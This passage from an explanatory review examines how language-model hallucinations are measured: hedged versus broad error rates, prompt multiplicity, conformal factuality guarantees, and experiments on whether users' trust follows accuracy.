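The broad rate is the same for all four replies, even though the second is clearly the most useful. The second reply does well on the narrow rate, but a reply that hedges everything gets the same score without helping the reader decide which items to check. The fourth reply casts doubt on the wrong items, and this doesn't worsen its narrow rate either.

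The main argument for the narrow definition is that it lets a model give uncertain answers instead of withholding them. If a well-calibrated model is 60% confident in each of a group of answers, it can avoid every error only by discarding the whole group, including the 60% that are right. Labelling the answers as uncertain keeps the right ones and warns the reader that some may be wrong. Yona and colleagues compare this to a doctor who doesn't know everything but whom patients trust for separating firm diagnoses from hypotheses.

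Yona and colleagues agree that hedging every answer is useless, and call for "faithful uncertainty", where a model's wording matches its internal confidence in each answer. They consider this more achievable than eliminating errors, because the wording has to match only the model's internal state, not the outside world. Current models still often use confident wording when their internal confidence is low. Training examples are hard to write because whether "I'm not sure" is the right wording depends on the model's knowledge, which changes during training. Even a perfectly faithful model would make some confident errors, which they call "honest mistakes" and still count as hallucinations.

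The broad rate is worth keeping for comparing what models get wrong. A false answer is still false after someone copies it into a database and drops the word "possibly". Graders do not have to decide how much doubt a phrase expresses, and a model cannot lower its rate just by hedging more. The narrow rate is better for judging whether a reader had fair warning, but only alongside the number of valid answers that the model hedged. For System Y, a report could give a spurious share of 20% overall and 3% among unmarked answers, and state that the system marked 12 valid answers as doubtful.

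Questions with several valid answers complicate faithfulness too. Yona and colleagues treat a model as uncertain if it would probably give a conflicting answer when asked again, and they exclude ambiguous questions. But two valid answers do not conflict, so a model that alternates between them need not hedge either.

### Errors that persist and errors that come and go

A model may give a false answer to one wording of a question but not to another. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) call this prompt multiplicity in *Rethinking Hallucinations*. A benchmark shows it if prompts that ask for the same thing lead a model to different answers on individual questions, even when overall accuracy hardly changes.

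They tested 16 models on eight benchmarks, mostly with multiple-choice questions. They shuffled the answer options for some benchmarks and the worked examples in the prompt for others, and for one they had a program paraphrase the text. They then measured "ambiguity", the share of questions on which at least two prompts produced different choices. The table shows two of the models on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, and Med-HALT, which tests medical knowledge.

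| Model | Benchmark | Average accuracy | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B Chat | TruthfulQA | 33.0% | 21.8% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | Med-HALT | 34.8% | 60.5% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | TruthfulQA | 39.3% | 17.1% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Med-HALT | 34.6% | 31.0% |

On Med-HALT, the two models have almost the same accuracy, and each model's accuracy had a standard deviation across prompts of less than half a percentage point. Yet Llama 2 changed its choice on about twice as many questions as the other model. *On the Role of Prompt Multiplicity in LLM Hallucination Evaluation*, an earlier workshop version from 2025, reported that more than half of the responses on some benchmarks switched between right and wrong.

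Ganesh and colleagues measured how stable a model's answers were by calculating the chance that two randomly chosen prompts give the same choice. They called a question prompt-agnostic if this chance was at least 0.8, and otherwise classed the answer as randomness, even if the benchmark's default prompt produced the right choice. A model that picks one option for 90% of prompts and another for the remaining 10% scores 0.9² + 0.1², or 0.82, just above the threshold. On TruthfulQA and Med-HALT, typical accuracy was 25–30%, but models were consistently right on only 15–20% of questions.

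Most errors on TruthfulQA persisted across prompts, while many on Med-HALT appeared under some prompts but not others. The two kinds of error do different harm. In one example, a pregnant woman needs treatment for suspected Lyme disease. One model changed its answer when the options were reordered, which might confuse a doctor but would also reveal the model's uncertainty. Another always chose tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy. Rewording the question would not expose that error, and every user would receive it.

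Ganesh and colleagues compared the average scores of four hallucination detectors across 16 models on three benchmarks. The scores differed significantly between consistent and inconsistent answers in 11 of 12 comparisons, but between right and wrong answers in only six. They conclude that the detectors identify consistency instead of correctness. But the six significant differences for correctness suggest that the detectors respond to both, though more reliably to consistency. The test also compares averages, so it does not measure how well a detector would sort individual answers.

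Giving models retrieved text made more answers consistently right, but it also turned many persistent errors into random ones, because differently worded questions retrieved different documents and the answers changed with them. A user who gets a wrong answer from such a system is therefore more likely to notice the error by asking again.

These models are several generations old, so the percentages do not describe current ones. For questions with several valid answers, the method would also have to label each answer valid or spurious and compare the labels instead of the answers. Otherwise, it would count variation among valid answers as randomness.

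### Errors that rewording can correct

Kim and colleagues also ask whether rewording can turn a wrong answer into a right one. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA, using 30 paraphrases of each question, several instructions and five settings for the randomness of the output. They sorted the questions that a model first got wrong into three groups:

- **Semantic illusion:** at least one variation produces the right answer.
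- **Expressed uncertainty:** no variation produces the right answer, but at least one leads the model to say that it is unsure.
- **Confabulation:** every variation produces a confident wrong answer.

Only semantic illusions and confabulations count as hallucinations in this scheme. The table shows each group's share of the wrong answers, measured with ten paraphrases. For the second row, the model's instructions included an invitation to say "I don't know".

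| Instructions | Semantic illusion | Confabulation | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62% | 36% | 2% |
| One invites "I don't know" | 64% | 4% | 32% |

Most confabulations therefore came from models that would express doubt if prompted to. But the second row does not show that users would see fewer confident errors, because a question moves into the uncertainty group if any variation produces an expression of doubt. The original reply may still have been confident and false, and a user who saw only that reply would have had no warning.

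The groups predict which errors are easy to correct. Seven methods that use uncertainty to detect errors corrected an average of about 30% of the semantic illusions they flagged, but only 2% to 4% of the confabulations. Methods that supply outside knowledge corrected about 20% of confabulations. With the invitation in place, the seven detectors missed half of the remaining confabulations. They gave their highest scores to answers that expressed uncertainty, so a detector can seem effective mainly by flagging answers that already contain a warning.

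"Recoverable" is a generous term for many semantic illusions. For a typical one, only about 13% to 17% of the paraphrases produced the right answer, and a user who tried several would have no obvious way to tell which answer was right. The same error can also count as persistent for Ganesh and colleagues and recoverable for Kim and colleagues. If a model answers correctly on three of 30 prompts and gives the same wrong answer on the other 27, its self-consistency is 0.82, which passes Ganesh and colleagues' test for persistence.

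Luck is a serious problem when a question has several valid answers. A model that guesses at random from 192 countries has a 4% chance of naming a neighbour of Austria on each attempt, and a 72% chance of naming at least one over 30 attempts. Its error would then count as a semantic illusion even though the model knows nothing about the subject. For questions like this, it would be safer to require a valid answer under most variations, or at least more often than guessing would produce one.

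### Guaranteed limits on false items

Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods that use questions with known answers to choose how cautious a system should be. *Conformal Prediction Sets with Limited False Positives* (Fisch, Schuster and colleagues, 2022) presents a version for questions with any number of valid answers, including none. One of its applications is drug discovery, where each false candidate wastes part of a laboratory's budget.

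Their method ranks the candidate answers by how likely they are to be valid and adds them to a set one at a time. A second program estimates how many false answers the set contains, and the method stops when this estimate passes a threshold. The threshold comes from *n* calibration questions whose valid answers are known. Let C be the set returned for a new question, Z its valid set and *k* the limit on false items. The user can choose either of two guarantees:

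- E[number of items in C but not in Z] ≤ k
- P(number of items in C but not in Z ≤ k) ≥ 1 − δ

The first limits the average number of false items, and the second limits the chance of exceeding *k* to δ. Both assume that the calibration questions and the new question are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. This is true if they are all random draws from the same source.

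Both guarantees are also marginal, so they hold on average over calibration sets and new questions, but not necessarily for a particular question. With *k* = 1, the first guarantee allows a system to return no false items on nine questions out of ten and ten false items on the tenth. Neither guarantee sets a minimum for recall. The method is designed to include as many valid answers as it can within the limit, but an empty set always satisfies both.

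Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, applied the approach to text from language models. In the usual procedure, a program splits a response into separate claims, gives each a confidence score and deletes those below a threshold. For a chosen error level α, the guarantee is

P(every remaining claim is true) ≥ 1 − α.

To find the threshold, the method calculates how strict the filter would have to be for each calibration response to contain only true claims. With 99 calibration responses and α = 0.1, it sorts the 99 resulting thresholds from lowest to highest and takes the 90th. The threshold a new response requires is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, so the chance that it is no higher than the chosen threshold is at least 90%.

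A promise that a whole response has a 90% chance of being error-free is stronger than a promise of 90% precision. In a ten-item list with independent errors, each item must be about 99% reliable for the list to meet that promise.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested such filters on biographies, maths problems and search questions, and found that strict settings often left little or nothing of the response. An empty response counts as a success because it contains no false claims. If a filter empties 80% of responses and half of the rest contain an error, it still meets a 90% guarantee, but a reader who receives any text has only a 50% chance that it is all true. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting how many responses are not empty and how many of those are free of error.

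They also found that the guarantee fails when the new questions differ from the calibration questions or when the text contains misleading material. *CARE* (2026), which tests conformal methods on medical summaries, reports more encouraging results. When its thresholds for limiting omissions were transferred between datasets, the failure rate stayed within the 15% limit in 19 of 20 cases and was 15.5% in the other. The thresholds' wide initial safety margin probably explains much of this result. *CARE* still recommends recalibrating for each new setting, because the formal guarantee no longer applies.

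Even when the setting stays the same, a guarantee may hold on average but fail for some topics. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes an extension by Cherian and colleagues that aims for guarantees within chosen groups of prompts. An incomplete reference list has the milder effect of making the filter stricter than necessary, because some valid claims in the calibration data look false. The filter then deletes more valid answers.

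Conformal methods can also produce a set of answers that is likely to contain an acceptable one. *Conformal Language Modeling* (2023) samples answers repeatedly, rejects poor ones and uses calibration data to decide when to stop. This suits a user who wants one good answer and can recognise it, but a limit on false items is better for someone who will act on everything in the list.

### Whether users' trust follows accuracy

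These methods matter only if people respond sensibly to what they see. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) distinguishes trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour. It cites experiments in which references increased trust even when they gave weak support. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) reports that people tend to trust answers with references, even invented references, until they check them.

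In *Hide or Highlight*, Do and Geyer (2025) compared five ways of presenting biographies written by ChatGPT, in which 43% of the facts were wrong. They showed the biographies to 148 employees of their own company, IBM. The participants also judged whether separate statements about each person were correct, and could check these statements on Wikipedia.

| Presentation | Trust (out of 5) | Statements judged correctly |
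|---|---|---|
| Original text | 3.22 | 78% |
| False content highlighted | 3.23 | 66% |
| True content highlighted | 3.31 | 78% |
| False content removed | 3.87 | 86% |
| False content made vague | 3.87 | 90% |

Removing or blurring the false content raised trust, and the increase was justified because those versions were more accurate. Highlighting the false content did not raise trust, even though it showed exactly which parts were wrong. Participants judged significantly more statements correctly when errors were removed or blurred than when they were highlighted, but not significantly more than with the original text.

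The experiment used human labels to decide what to hide, so it tests a perfect detector. A real detector would miss some errors and hide some valid content. The missed errors would stay in a text that readers now trust more. Do and Geyer acknowledge that detection may be inaccurate and say their findings do not apply to high-stakes decisions that need human oversight.

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) used the imperfect uncertainty signals that models now produce. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty signals, and the others saw them for the whole answer, for each reasoning step or for each word.

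| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| Whole answer | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| Each reasoning step | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Each word | 89% | 57% | 65% |

People in every group agreed with the AI more often when it was right, so their reliance partly followed accuracy. But this was equally true of the group that saw no uncertainty, and final accuracy did not differ significantly between groups. Marking individual words increased agreement overall. Marking reasoning steps reduced checking, with participants clicking links on 32% of questions instead of 56%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that these participants felt able to judge reliability from the display itself. That would be sensible if the marks were accurate, but models' uncertainty estimates are often overconfident. The result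 is therefore better evidence that poor marks do not help than that accurate marks would not, for which it is weak evidence.

In the largest of these experiments, 5,151 people each saw one chatbot answer about gardening, maths or medicine (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026, *When Should I Trust This?*). Some answers came with a confidence label, a percentage or sources. These had a small effect on first impressions, but the effect disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was correct. Outside an experiment, users often never learn this, so they may act on their first impression.

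Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight users, who disagreed about what a confidence percentage means. Some took it as the chance that the answer is correct, others as the proportion of the answer that is accurate, and others as the proportion that comes from the cited source. The first two readings can give very different percentages for a list. If each of ten items independently has an 85% chance of being valid, about 85% of the list should be accurate, but the chance that the whole list is correct is about 20%. Labelling such a list "85% confident" could therefore mislead a careful reader even if the model is perfectly calibrated.
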